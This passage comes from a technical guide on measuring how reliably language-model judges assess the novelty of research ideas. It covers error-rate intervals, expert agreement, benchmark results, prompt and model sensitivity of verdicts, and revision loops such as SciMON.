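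(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The interval for the false-pass rate runs from roughly 10% to 35%, so the judge might let through anywhere from one non-novel idea in ten to one in three. The false-reject rate is based on only 20 ideas, and its interval is 11% to 47%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many ideas. For example, 32 passes among 160 non-novel ideas would give a false-pass interval of 15% to 27%. Even if none of 40 non-novel ideas passed, the true false-pass rate could still be about 9%.

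Of the 23 accepted ideas in the table, 8 (35%) are old. This share is not the same as either rate, and with the same judge it would be 71% if only one in ten of the generator's ideas were novel.

When passes are rare, a builder may sample equal numbers of passed and rejected ideas, but the counts then need to be weighted by the size of each group. Suppose the judge passes 100 ideas out of 1,000, and experts label 30 from each group. They find 12 old ideas among the 30 passes and 27 among the 30 rejections. In the unweighted sample, the false-pass rate (the share of old ideas that pass) is 12/39, or 31%. Scaled up to all 1,000 ideas, 40 old ideas passed and 810 were rejected, so the rate is under 5%. The false-reject rate (the share of new ideas that are rejected) rises from 14% to 60% with the same weighting. Without it, a builder would conclude that the judge is too lenient when it is actually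 too strict.

The builder should either fix the threshold before anyone looks at the labels, or choose it on half of the ideas and measure the judge's errors on the other half. Trying ten thresholds on the same 60 ideas and keeping the best makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

Rank correlation answers a different question, which is whether the judge puts ideas in the same order as the experts. Spearman's version, for n ideas without ties, is

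ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an idea's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If experts rank five ideas 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 0.8. Because ρ depends only on the order, it cannot reveal a judge that is too lenient. A system that only ranks a pool can rely on the correlation, while a loop that stops at a threshold needs the error rates as well.

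### How far experts agree

The judge's results can't be interpreted without knowing how often experts agree with each other. Si and colleagues had 79 researchers in natural language processing review three groups of 49 proposals each: some written by experts, some by an AI agent, and some that a person had picked from the agent's output. On a ten-point novelty scale, the agent's proposals averaged 5.64 and the experts' 4.84. Si and colleagues then split each proposal's reviewers at random, used one half's reviews to find the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, and found that the other half agreed 56.1% of the time. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in a consistency experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models submitted to ICLR in 2024. Agreement was probably higher in those two cases because reviewers of finished papers can look at results.

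That agreement figure uses review scores in general, not novelty ratings alone. Even the novelty ratings reflected other opinions of the proposal. They correlated at 0.72 with ratings of how exciting it was, and hardly at all with ratings of its feasibility.

In *TASTE*, a benchmark from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tried to get better labels from the same kind of disagreement. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair that researcher had not talked to. Agreement was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it reached 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

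Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% across all confidence levels afterward, slightly lower than before. The improvement appeared only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researchers were confident. Averaging two partners' original scores did not help either, which suggests that the confident researchers gained something from the conversations that averaging did not provide. Dropping the uncertain cases is sensible for a benchmark, but a loop's judge has to assess every idea, so a builder who drops the cases that experts find hard will measure error rates on an easier set than the judge will face.

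The recorded discussions are useful for designing a labelling study. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how a technique or future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
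| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Asking only about novelty should remove much of the disagreement over expectations and weights. Experts can correct misreadings and gaps in knowledge on a second look, and an earlier paper that one of them missed often settles whether an idea is novel. The procedure therefore has experts discuss their disagreements, preferably with links to the earlier work, before they agree on a label.

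### What low agreement implies for a judge

A simple model shows what an agreement figure means. Suppose that each expert labels an idea correctly with probability q, and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

A = q² + (1 − q)².

A perfect judge would match a single expert with probability q. When experts agree with each other 68% of the time, q is 0.80, and when they agree 56% of the time, q is 0.67. In the second case, even a judge that never erred would appear to be right only two thirds of the time.

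A judge can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. A judge that only matches the experts' rate of agreement has, in this model, the accuracy of one expert, which at q = 0.67 means it is wrong on about a third of ideas. When human agreement is low, matching it is weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

Poor labels also distort the measured error rates. At q = 0.67, a majority vote of three experts is right about 75% of the time, and a vote of five about 80%. If half the ideas are novel and a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would seem to have a false-pass rate of 25%. Experts can recheck the ideas on which the judge and the label disagree, but if they recheck only those, every correction will favour the judge. They should also recheck some ideas on which the two agree, without knowing which are which.

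The model's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. Experts from one field may all miss the same paper in another, which raises their agreement but not their accuracy. Si and colleagues raise a related problem for judge models, that matching human agreement may mean "trading variance for bias". Random mistakes by different experts partly cancel out, but a judge that scores confident writing as original does so in every round, so averaging over more rounds doesn't remove the error.

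### Scores that stay in the middle

RINoBench tests judges on far more ideas than a builder could practically label. Schopf and Färber (2026) built it in *Is this Idea Novel?* from ICLR 2022 and 2023 submissions and reviewers' scores for technical and empirical novelty. They removed papers whose scores differed by more than one point, averaged the remaining papers' scores, and converted the averages to a five-point rubric. On this rubric, 1 means that every aspect already exists, 3 covers new combinations and new settings for known methods, and 5 means a highly innovative idea. A language model condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach. After further quality checks, 1,381 ideas remained, each with the titles and abstracts of about 25 works cited in the original paper. Judges are given this related work, so the benchmark tests their judgement but not their ability to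 find related papers.

Seven models scored 277 of the ideas and explained their scores. They mostly gave 3s and 4s, and none correctly identified any of the 15 ideas in the lowest category. Schopf and Färber's main measure is the F1 score, averaged over the five categories. For each category, it combines the share of that category's ideas that the model finds with the share of the model's guesses for that category that are right. GPT-5 did best with 17.2 out of 100, which is lower than the score of about 18.5 expected from picking at random.

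All seven models had a larger average error on this test set than a judge that gave every idea a 3. That judge would be off by 0.86 points on average, compared with 0.93 for GPT-5 and about one point for the others. A judge can keep its average error low by scoring near the middle of the scale, so a builder should always compare that error with the error of a constant score.

These measures penalize a judge that ranks ideas well but gives them similar scores. If it gives 3s to weak ideas and 4s to strong ones, a threshold of 4 may still work. But the threshold can't be chosen from the rubric's wording alone, because a threshold of 3 would pass nearly everything, including minor variations of existing work. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes the same pattern on a wider range of research ideas. Experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the models' ratings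 clustered in the upper middle of the scale, so almost everything was rated acceptable. Models also rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones.

The explanations in RINoBench were much better than the scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and under 1% of its own points lacked support in the material. Another language model matched the points, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between explanations and scores is large. This gap limits what a builder can learn by reading a judge's logs, as Rajasekaran did when tuning his judge for web design, because a judge can list the right overlaps and differences and still give a 4 to an idea that reviewers put at 2.

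RINoBench's labels share a weakness of conference reviews, in which judgments of novelty and quality tend to go together. Its papers are also old enough that the models may have been trained on them. GPT-5 is well behind the best current models, so the scores are more useful for identifying a type of error to look for than for estimating how common it is in a judge built today.

### A preference for machine-written questions

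Expert labels can reveal an error that a test on human ideas alone would miss. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) introduces RQ-Bench, which is built from 746 recent computer science papers. Language models reconstructed 1,434 research questions from these papers. Other models then read the earlier papers behind each question and wrote five questions of their own.

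For 50 of these cases, two experts and two judge models compared the authors' question with the best of five from GPT-5.5. They had to say which question was less obvious without knowing where either came from.

| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
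| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, but each expert-judge pair agreed in only 22% to 40%. Low agreement between the experts cannot explain this, because random disagreement would not push both judges towards the machine's question and both experts away from it. The experts' preference for the authors' questions deserves a little less weight, because those questions came from published, well-cited papers that an expert may have recognised, and models reconstructed them with the finished paper in view. The machine's questions also had an advantage, since GPT-5.5 entered its best question out of five.

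Experts said that many of the generated questions sounded like research gaps but were narrow, often a small adjustment to one background paper. Embeddings did not detect this, since the authors' questions were on average slightly closer to the background papers than the generated ones. So Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges directly how far each question was tied to a single source. The judges now favoured the authors' question in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. Their choices matched the first expert's verdicts on obviousness 72% to 76% of the time, but the second expert's only 46% to 50% of the time.

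This is weaker evidence for asking about narrowness than it appears. Always choosing the authors' question, without reading either one, would have matched the first expert in 78% of cases and the second in 56%. Asking about narrowness corrected the judges' overall lean, but there is little sign that it helped them tell which individual questions the experts would find obvious.

Sinhahajari and colleagues used a second sample of 50 to test whether broader questions would close the gap. They removed some restrictions from the generator's prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote questions that were less tied to their sources. Experts still preferred the authors' questions, by 62% and 56%. Gemini as judge preferred the generated ones by 50% to 22%, and DeepSeek was almost evenly split. Gemini's novelty scores for the generated questions fell even though the questions were broader, with originality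 dropping from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. A revision loop that followed those scores could steer its generator back towards narrow questions.

It is useful for a builder to ask experts why they rejected an idea, because a reason that keeps appearing can become a separate question for the judge. The builder then has to validate that question on new ideas.

### Evidence in the judges' favour

Some validations have gone better. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) uses a judge to determine whether anyone has already applied a given solution to a given research problem. Its scorer follows the Idea Novelty Checker, except that it selects the final ten papers using embeddings alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads these papers and returns either a score from 1 to 10 or a plain verdict.

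Shen and colleagues tested the judge on 98 proposals from Si and colleagues' study, half written by people and half by AI. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the reviewers' mean novelty rating and 0.36 with their median. Its yes-or-no verdicts on novelty matched the reviewers' majority view in 60% of cases, counting a median rating above 5 as a yes, and in 63% when the mean was used instead. Pairs of reviewers agreed in 57% of cases. The judge's scores differed from a single reviewer's by 1.70 points on average, compared with 1.73 between two reviewers. They also cite the Agentic Reviewer, for which the correlation was 0.42 between model and human and 0.41 between humans.

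This is evidence that the judge's scores reflect something experts see. A correlation of 0.41 on 98 ideas is very unlikely to be chance, and the judge did better than the evaluators Si and colleagues had tried two years earlier, although the two studies used different measures. The results do not quite show that the judge matches an expert. Shen and colleagues note that comparing the judge with an average of several reviewers may favour it slightly, since an average is less noisy than one person's rating.

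The size of that advantage is easy to work out. If single experts correlate at r with each other, and the judge also correlates at r with each of them, its correlation with the mean of k experts is

r / √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k).

With r = 0.40, this gives 0.48 for two experts and 0.52 for three. A judge exactly as good as one expert should therefore correlate clearly more strongly with the experts' mean than the experts do with each other. If its correlation with the mean only equals the correlation between experts, it is a weaker rater than they are. Wang and colleagues make the same uneven comparison in their study of retrieved literature, where three PhD students rated 20 ideas. They compare the judge with the students' mean, but compare the students with each other one at a time. A fair test compares the judge with single experts, or leaves out one expert at a time and compares both that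 expert and the judge with the mean of the rest.

The average difference of 1.70 points is weak evidence that the judge agrees with the reviewers. The reviewers' novelty ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, giving every proposal the average rating would have produced an average difference of about 1.5 points. The proposals also date from 2024, before the judge's training ended. They concern language models, whereas Shen and colleagues applied the judge to biomedicine.

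### Results on newer models

TASTE includes models up to the summer of 2026, but it measures which proposal researchers prefer overall, not which is more novel. Its 92 pairs are drawn from 50 proposals, and in each pair a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with those labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, did no better than chance. The confidence interval for that 60% is about 50% to 69%, and the true uncertainty is greater because some proposals appear in ten pairs.

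Models often chose the proposal that answered its prompt better, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared a prompt, though there were only 18 such pairs. A novelty judge may also be more accurate if it can't see the generator's instructions.

Baig and colleagues also asked those five models separately which proposal was more important, more tractable and more novel. The novelty answers correlated with the researchers' overall preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, compared with 0.07 to 0.23 for the importance answers. Yet the models' own overall preferences followed their importance answers and were almost unrelated to their novelty answers. The researchers gave overall preferences, not novelty labels, so these results cannot validate a novelty judge. They do suggest that a model can give more useful answers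 when asked one narrow question than when asked for a general verdict.

In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (November 2026), Aguilar Martín compared his own novelty ratings with the mean rating of a panel of newer judge models, drawn from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The rank correlations were −0.32 and 0.36 for two batches of computer game ideas, 0.34 for research ideas and 0.13 for patents. Aguilar Martín made only 80 ratings and is not an expert in most of the fields. With about 20 ideas in a batch, a correlation of 0.36 has a confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so the difference between the two batches of games may be mostly noise.

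Aguilar Martín explains the weak agreement by the different comparisons that he and the judges made. The judges saw the five nearest existing items and seemed to reward specific wording that was unfamiliar next to those five. He asked whether the concept already existed anywhere, and on patents he rated every group of ideas 1.2 to 3.0 points lower than the judges did. Some of that difference is judge error and some comes from the different comparisons, but we can't tell from his data how much comes from each. A builder can avoid this problem by asking experts whether each idea is new compared with the documents the judge saw, and separately whether they know of it from anywhere else. If the judge passes an idea that isn't new compared with those documents, the judge made a mistake, but if experts know the idea only from elsewhere, the search probably missed it.

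## Testing whether the verdict survives a change of prompt or model

The error rates from a labelling study apply only to the model and prompt used in it. Builders often reword the prompt, switch to a cheaper model or start showing the judge related papers, and assume that the old error rates still roughly hold. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Noy Sternlicht and colleagues tested that assumption for novelty judges and found that one small edit could change more than half of a judge's verdicts.

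### Two sets of ideas and six judges

To find ideas whose novelty was fairly clear, Sternlicht and colleagues took the submissions to ICLR 2026 and had Claude Opus 4.6 extract every passage where a reviewer affirmed or disputed the work's originality. A person checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

A submission counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. It counted as low-novelty if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected it with ratings in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 low-novelty ones. Each idea was the paper's abstract with the experimental results taken out.

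The human-only set contains both groups. The human-plus-generated set keeps the 154 novel ideas and replaces the others with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received only the name of a research area and wrote each idea in one attempt, without looking anything up. Pairwise judging compared two ideas from the same area, while pointwise judging assessed whether a single idea was novel enough for a top conference.

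Six models served as judges: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their training data ended before the submission deadline. All started from the same reference setup, with high reasoning effort, no related papers, and a prompt that defined novelty and warned against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods. A pointwise verdict was the majority of three calls. A pairwise verdict took six calls, three with the ideas in each order, and a 3–3 split counted as a tie. The researchers then changed one thing at a time so they could trace any shift in the results to its cause.

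### The effect of one sentence

Two of the alternative prompts were nearly identical. One told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. The other left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. The table shows the share of pairs in the human-plus-generated set that each judge got right, counting ties as errors.

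| Judge | Reference prompt | Reviewers mentioned | Reviewers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 100% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 79% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 94% | 41% |

When the prompt left out the reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the same 154 pairs fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below the 50% expected from guessing. Its verdict changed on 86 of the pairs (55.8%).

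On the human-only set, the same edit lowered GPT-5.4's result by about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by about 21. A builder who tested both judges on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, but it was the least steady of the six judges on generated ideas.

It isn't clear why the sentence matters so much. Mentioning reviewers may turn the task into spotting the idea that looks like an accepted paper, which could be easier than judging novelty. Writing style alone does not explain the effect. When Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, the gap between the two prompts widened for GPT-5.4, which was correct 90% of the time with one and 22% with the other. The judge may still have recognised the substance of a typical conference paper.

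Other edits helped some judges and hurt others. In pointwise judging of the human-plus-generated set, deleting the warnings about trivial novelty raised Sonnet 4.5's macro-F1 from 69.1 to 81.8 but lowered Opus 4.5's from 78.4 to 70.3. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for novel and non-novel ideas. In pairwise judging of the same set, the deletion hurt all six judges. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore need retesting with another.

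Smaller models show the same pattern. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, compared several prompting methods for nine open models on RINoBench and found that none of the methods was consistently the best. They got better results by training a simple classifier to predict the novelty rating from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning, instead of using the score the model would have written. The classifier's F1 scores were 20.0 to 25.2, not far above the roughly 18.5 expected from guessing, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

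In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, lowering the reasoning effort from high to low reduced performance by at most 7 points and usually made no significant difference. As a pointwise judge, GPT-5.4 performed about 6 points better with less reasoning on both sets.

### Ties and the order of the ideas

The pairwise judges had to pick one idea on every call, so a tie means that a judge's calls contradicted each other. With the reference prompt, Sonnet 4.5 tied on 12% of the human-only pairs and 35% of the pairs with a generated idea, while Opus 4.5 tied on 5% and 18%. Even Opus 4.6, which almost never tied in the reference setup, tied on 36% of human-only pairs with a prompt only about which idea was novel.

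A judge's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on how ties are counted. With that same short prompt, Opus 4.5 scored 58% on the human-plus-generated pairs when ties counted as errors, and 77% when each tie counted as half right. A builder needs to know how ties were counted to interpret a reported accuracy.

Many ties come from position bias, the tendency to prefer an idea because of where it appears in the prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues also ran the judges with just one call in each order, so a tie meant that the judge had picked the same position both times. Sonnet 4.5 did this on 54% of the human-plus-generated pairs, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each call. Opus 4.6 did it on 6.5%. Order also affects verdicts on summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order changed between 24% and 53%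 of verdicts, depending on which of four models was the judge.

The order of two options affects a judge's verdict most when the judge can barely separate them. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which tested judges on how easy texts are to understand, found position bias mostly on close pairs. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examined a judge that reports its confidence, reversing the order changed 46% of the verdicts given with confidence below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 given with confidence of at least 0.9. A verdict that depends on the order is therefore a useful sign that the judge has no real preference. However, a consistent verdict may still be wrong, since the most consistent judges in *Pair Difficulty Matters* did not necessarily rank the texts most accurately.

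### When related papers mislead the judge

Sternlicht and colleagues tried to improve the judges by showing them five relevant abstracts for each idea, all published at least six months before the conference deadline. The largest gain was about 16 points, for Opus 4.5 as a pairwise judge on the human-plus-generated set. Most of the other judges changed little, and some did slightly worse.

Many individual verdicts changed even though the averages moved little. As a pointwise judge on the human-plus-generated set, GPT-5.4 changed 22 correct verdicts to wrong ones when given the papers. Its macro-F1 still rose from 70.5 to 72.5, so it must have corrected roughly as many wrong verdicts. The researchers read the judge's reasoning for ten of the harmful changes and found errors in both directions.

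One idea combined two known methods of measuring the distance between probability distributions. When GPT-5.4 judged it without seeing related papers, it wrote that the ingredients were not new but called the combination "a genuinely new synthesis". The paper's reviewers had also praised it. The search then returned one paper on each method. GPT-5.4 matched each half of the idea to a paper and dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients", although neither paper contained the combination.

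The opposite error occurred with ChemoSense, a generated proposal for a system that learns about taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. Judging from memory alone, GPT-5.4 rejected it as a broad combination of known components. When given the retrieved papers, it accepted the proposal because each paper covered only a part of it, such as predicting smells from molecules or matching recipes to photographs.

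The prompt's wording probably contributed to the second error, because it defined novelty relative to the five papers provided. The judge treated those papers as if they were the whole field. A builder can tell the judge that the papers are only examples and that it should also use information from its training, but would then have to test that instruction like any other change to the prompt.

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested whether a better search would solve the problem. They built a judge on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any of the six, and let it search the research literature any number of times before deciding. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the human-plus-generated set. That was 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and about level with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, at ten times the cost.

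### Specialised judges

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested two judges designed to assess novelty, the Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist's judge, which both search for papers before deciding. The table compares their results on the human-plus-generated set with those of the least expensive plain prompt, which used low reasoning effort and no search. The numbers of false rejects and false passes follow from the study's separate F1 scores for novel and non-novel ideas.

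| Judge | Model | Novel ideas rejected (of 154) | Generated ideas passed (of 154) | Macro-F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Opus 4.6 | 43 | 1 | 0.85 | $2.59 |
| Plain prompt | GPT-5.4 | 66 | 3 | 0.77 | $4.77 |
| AI Scientist | Opus 4.6 | 15 | 54 | 0.77 | $82.05 |
| AI Scientist | GPT-5.4 | 131 | 0 | 0.48 | $28.41 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | Opus 4.6 | 15 | 89 | 0.64 | $30.66 |
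| Idea Novelty Checker | GPT-5.4 | 12 | 117 | 0.53 | $31.10 |

With the same model, the plain prompt scored 8 to 29 points higher than the specialised judges across the two sets, at as little as 1/32 of the cost. But the types of error may matter more to a builder than the overall scores. With GPT-5.4, the AI Scientist's judge rejected 85% of the novel ideas, which would end most listing loops almost at once and keep a revision loop running for a long time. With Opus 4.6, it accepted 35% of the generated ideas, and a revision loop could easily stop on one of them. The procedure and instructions were the same, so changing only the model would have turned a very strict judge into a lenient one.

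In 2025, Shahid and colleagues reported that the Idea Novelty Checker agreed with experts about 13% more than existing approaches. Simra Shahid also co-wrote the new study, so the weaker result does not come from a rival group. Part of the difference probably comes from how novelty is defined. The checker accepts an idea that differs from every retrieved paper in some respect, whereas the new labels require an idea to be original enough for a top conference. Many of the checker's 117 false passes may be ideas that nobody had published in exactly that form but that an expert would call routine.

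### Comparing two generators

Researchers also use novelty judges to decide which of two idea-generating systems is better. Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether these verdicts survive a change of prompt by pairing ideas from Opus 4.5 with those from Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with those from GPT-5.1. Changing the prompt altered between 24% and 34% of the verdicts on average, and up to 56% for a single judge.

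In the most extreme case, Sonnet 4.5 as judge preferred the Opus ideas in 38% of pairs with the reference prompt and in 67% when the prompt mentioned reviewers. The 38% counts ties as losses, and this judge often declares ties, so the figure does not prove that the judge preferred the Sonnet ideas. But reporting only one of these figures would give a very different impression from reporting only the other. By contrast, the share that the GPT judges awarded to the stronger system moved by at most 7 points.

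Some of those changes would have happened even without a new prompt. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics questions, then ran the same comparison again. The verdict (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the questions, although Yorke had set the judge's temperature to zero to minimise randomness. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 changes favoured one model and 49 favoured the other.

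That kind of noise does little harm in a comparison of two systems' totals, but a generation loop acts on each verdict separately, so the errors don't cancel out. When Yorke also replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall score moved by 0.18 points while 38% of the outcomes changed. A builder who checked only the average score would conclude that the two judges were interchangeable.

### How much depends on the labels

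Nobody rated most of the generated ideas in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. The paper assumed that each idea was less novel than the conference paper it was paired with, because an older model had written the idea in one attempt from the name of a field. If some of those ideas were more novel than their paired papers, a judge that preferred them was right but was marked wrong, and the accuracy figures are too low.

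To check the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which ideas came from a machine or what the judge had decided. Opus 4.6 had got 25 of them wrong, so the assumption was most likely to fail on these pairs. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This makes widespread mislabelling unlikely, although it is one person's opinion and the professor followed the same instructions as the judges, including the warning about haphazard combinations.

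The human-only set has a different weakness. Its novel ideas also come from the better papers, so a judge can score well by recognising quality rather than novelty. Liu and Zhai found the same problem in older ICLR ratings.

These doubts affect the accuracy figures, including those for retrieval and the specialised judges, but not the count of changed verdicts. If a judge prefers idea A under one prompt and idea B under another, at most one of those verdicts is right, whatever the label is.

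A builder could reasonably have chosen either prompt to measure novelty, and the choice would have reversed the verdict on half the pairs. Reviewers can be wrong about which idea is novel, so the two prompts are different questions, and that may excuse a judge for a few of the reversals. The six judges are also older than the best current models, which may be steadier. A builder can only find out by testing the judge that the loop will use.

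### A test with 50 ideas

A builder can run a small version of this study without any expert labels.

1. Fix 50 of the generator's own ideas, including some that the judge rejects, along with any related papers that the judge will see.
2. Choose the changes in advance: a reworded prompt, another judge model, a different order for the papers or the pair, and each idea rewritten as a purpose and a mechanism. Each version should be one that the builder would have been willing to use.
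3. Run the normal setup twice and each changed setup twice.
4. Count how many verdicts differ between each changed setup and the normal one, and between the two runs of each setup.
5. Mark an idea as undecided if any run gave it a different verdict from the others.

Running everything twice separates the effect of a change from the judge's ordinary noise. If D(A, B) is the share of verdicts that differ between setups A and B, Yorke's measure is

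excess = D(A, B) − (D(A, A) + D(B, B)) / 2,

where D(A, A) and D(B, B) come from the unchanged reruns. Suppose that the hospital kitchen's judge gives these results:

| Setup | Verdicts that differ from the normal setup | Verdicts that differ on a rerun | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 4 | – |
| Reworded prompt | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Another judge model | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| Papers in another order | 5 | 4 | 1 |
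| Purpose and mechanism only | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The order of the papers has almost no effect here beyond the usual noise, while the choice of model has a large one. With 50 ideas, the test can only detect large effects. For example, a count of 13 out of 50 is 26%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 40%. The whole test takes 500 calls with a pointwise judge. Sternlicht and colleagues paid $4.91 for 308 single calls to Opus 4.6 with high reasoning effort, and at that price the test would cost about $8.

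The rerun column needs to be read first, because a noisy judge can appear insensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, and repeated each instruction. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating 62.8% of the time when the wording changed and 63.0% when it didn't. The excess disagreement from rewording is almost zero, but only because the judge already changed more than a third of its ratings when the instruction stayed the same. Averaging more calls can reduce that noise without making the judge less sensitive to wording, and *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a judge can improve on one of these while getting worse on the other.

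Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that rewording reduced agreement most when judges rated items from 1 to 5. Converting those ratings to high or low afterwards recovered 59% of the lost agreement, because many of the changes were between neighbouring scores. A robustness test should therefore count changes in the verdict that controls the loop, such as pass or fail, rather than every movement from 3 to 4.

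The test should also run through the loop's own code, because a judge that seems consistent when tested by hand may be much less consistent inside the finished system. When Bellibatlu and colleagues moved Claude Haiku 4.5 from direct calls to an agent program that judged items in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%.

Testing more variants will leave more ideas undecided, because almost any verdict will change if a builder tries enough prompts. A short list of plausible changes is therefore more useful than a long one. Across 17 runs of eight prompts, Yorke found that only 26% of the questions kept the same outcome. Most of the unstable verdicts were near-ties. Rerunning the normal setup changed 43% of the outcomes that started as exact ties, but only about 5% of those with a wide margin.

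*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) used a similar rule in a loop that improves machine-learning code. The judge compared two proposed changes in both orders and gave no verdict if its answers disagreed. This reduced the variation between runs from 5.1 points to 1.7, but consistent verdicts could still be wrong. After the loop had accumulated three or more successful changes, the judge gave consistent verdicts on 85% of pairs, up from 76%, but the accuracy of those verdicts fell from 83% to 57%.

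A judge that rejects every idea would pass this test perfectly, so stability can't replace the expert labels. If two prompts are equally stable, the loop should use the one whose verdicts match the expert labels more often. Ideas whose verdict changes with the prompt or model are the best ones to send to an expert. Until someone has reviewed them, the loop should record them as undecided, separately from passes and failures.

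## Stopping when a revised idea passes

Once a builder knows how often a judge errs, they can work out what a revision loop will return. The loop runs as follows:

1. The generator drafts an idea for a stated problem.
2. The loop searches for related work, using the draft as the query.
3. The judge reads the draft and the search results, and returns a score with reasons.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the loop ends and outputs the draft.
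5. If not, the generator receives its draft, the judge's reasons and the prior work that the search found. It writes a new draft, and the loop returns to step 2.
6. If the loop reaches its round limit, it ends without an idea.

The search has to run again in every round because a revised idea is close to different papers. When the hospital kitchen's proposal changes from weighing trays to tracking medication times, the relevant papers are about drugs and appetite. A run that reaches the limit in step 6 should return nothing, because the judge has just rejected its last draft. Some systems have no such limit. According to Liu and colleagues, the Chain-of-Ideas agent can regenerate a rejected idea any number of times.

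### SciMON: revise until nothing is too similar

The design goes back to *SCIMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023), a system that suggests ideas for research on language processing. A model such as GPT-4 reads a problem and a key term and writes a short idea. The loop embeds the idea and finds the 20 closest ideas from earlier papers. It adds every one with a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the next prompt, with an instruction to write something "significantly different from the existing research". The loop stops when all 20 are below 0.6, which is equivalent to requiring a score above 0.4 on the embedding formula 1 − max cos.

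Suppose a draft's closest earlier ideas have similarity scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58. The first two go back to the generator. If the next draft's closest match scores 0.57, the loop stops, even if that draft differs from the last one mainly in its wording.

Five annotators compared revised ideas with the originals on a sample of 70 problems. In the variant that Wang and colleagues tested most fully, the first revision changed the idea substantially in 88.9% of cases and made it more novel in 55.6%. A second revision made 57.8% of the remaining ideas more novel. When the feedback did not make an idea more novel, the annotators saw no loss of novelty.

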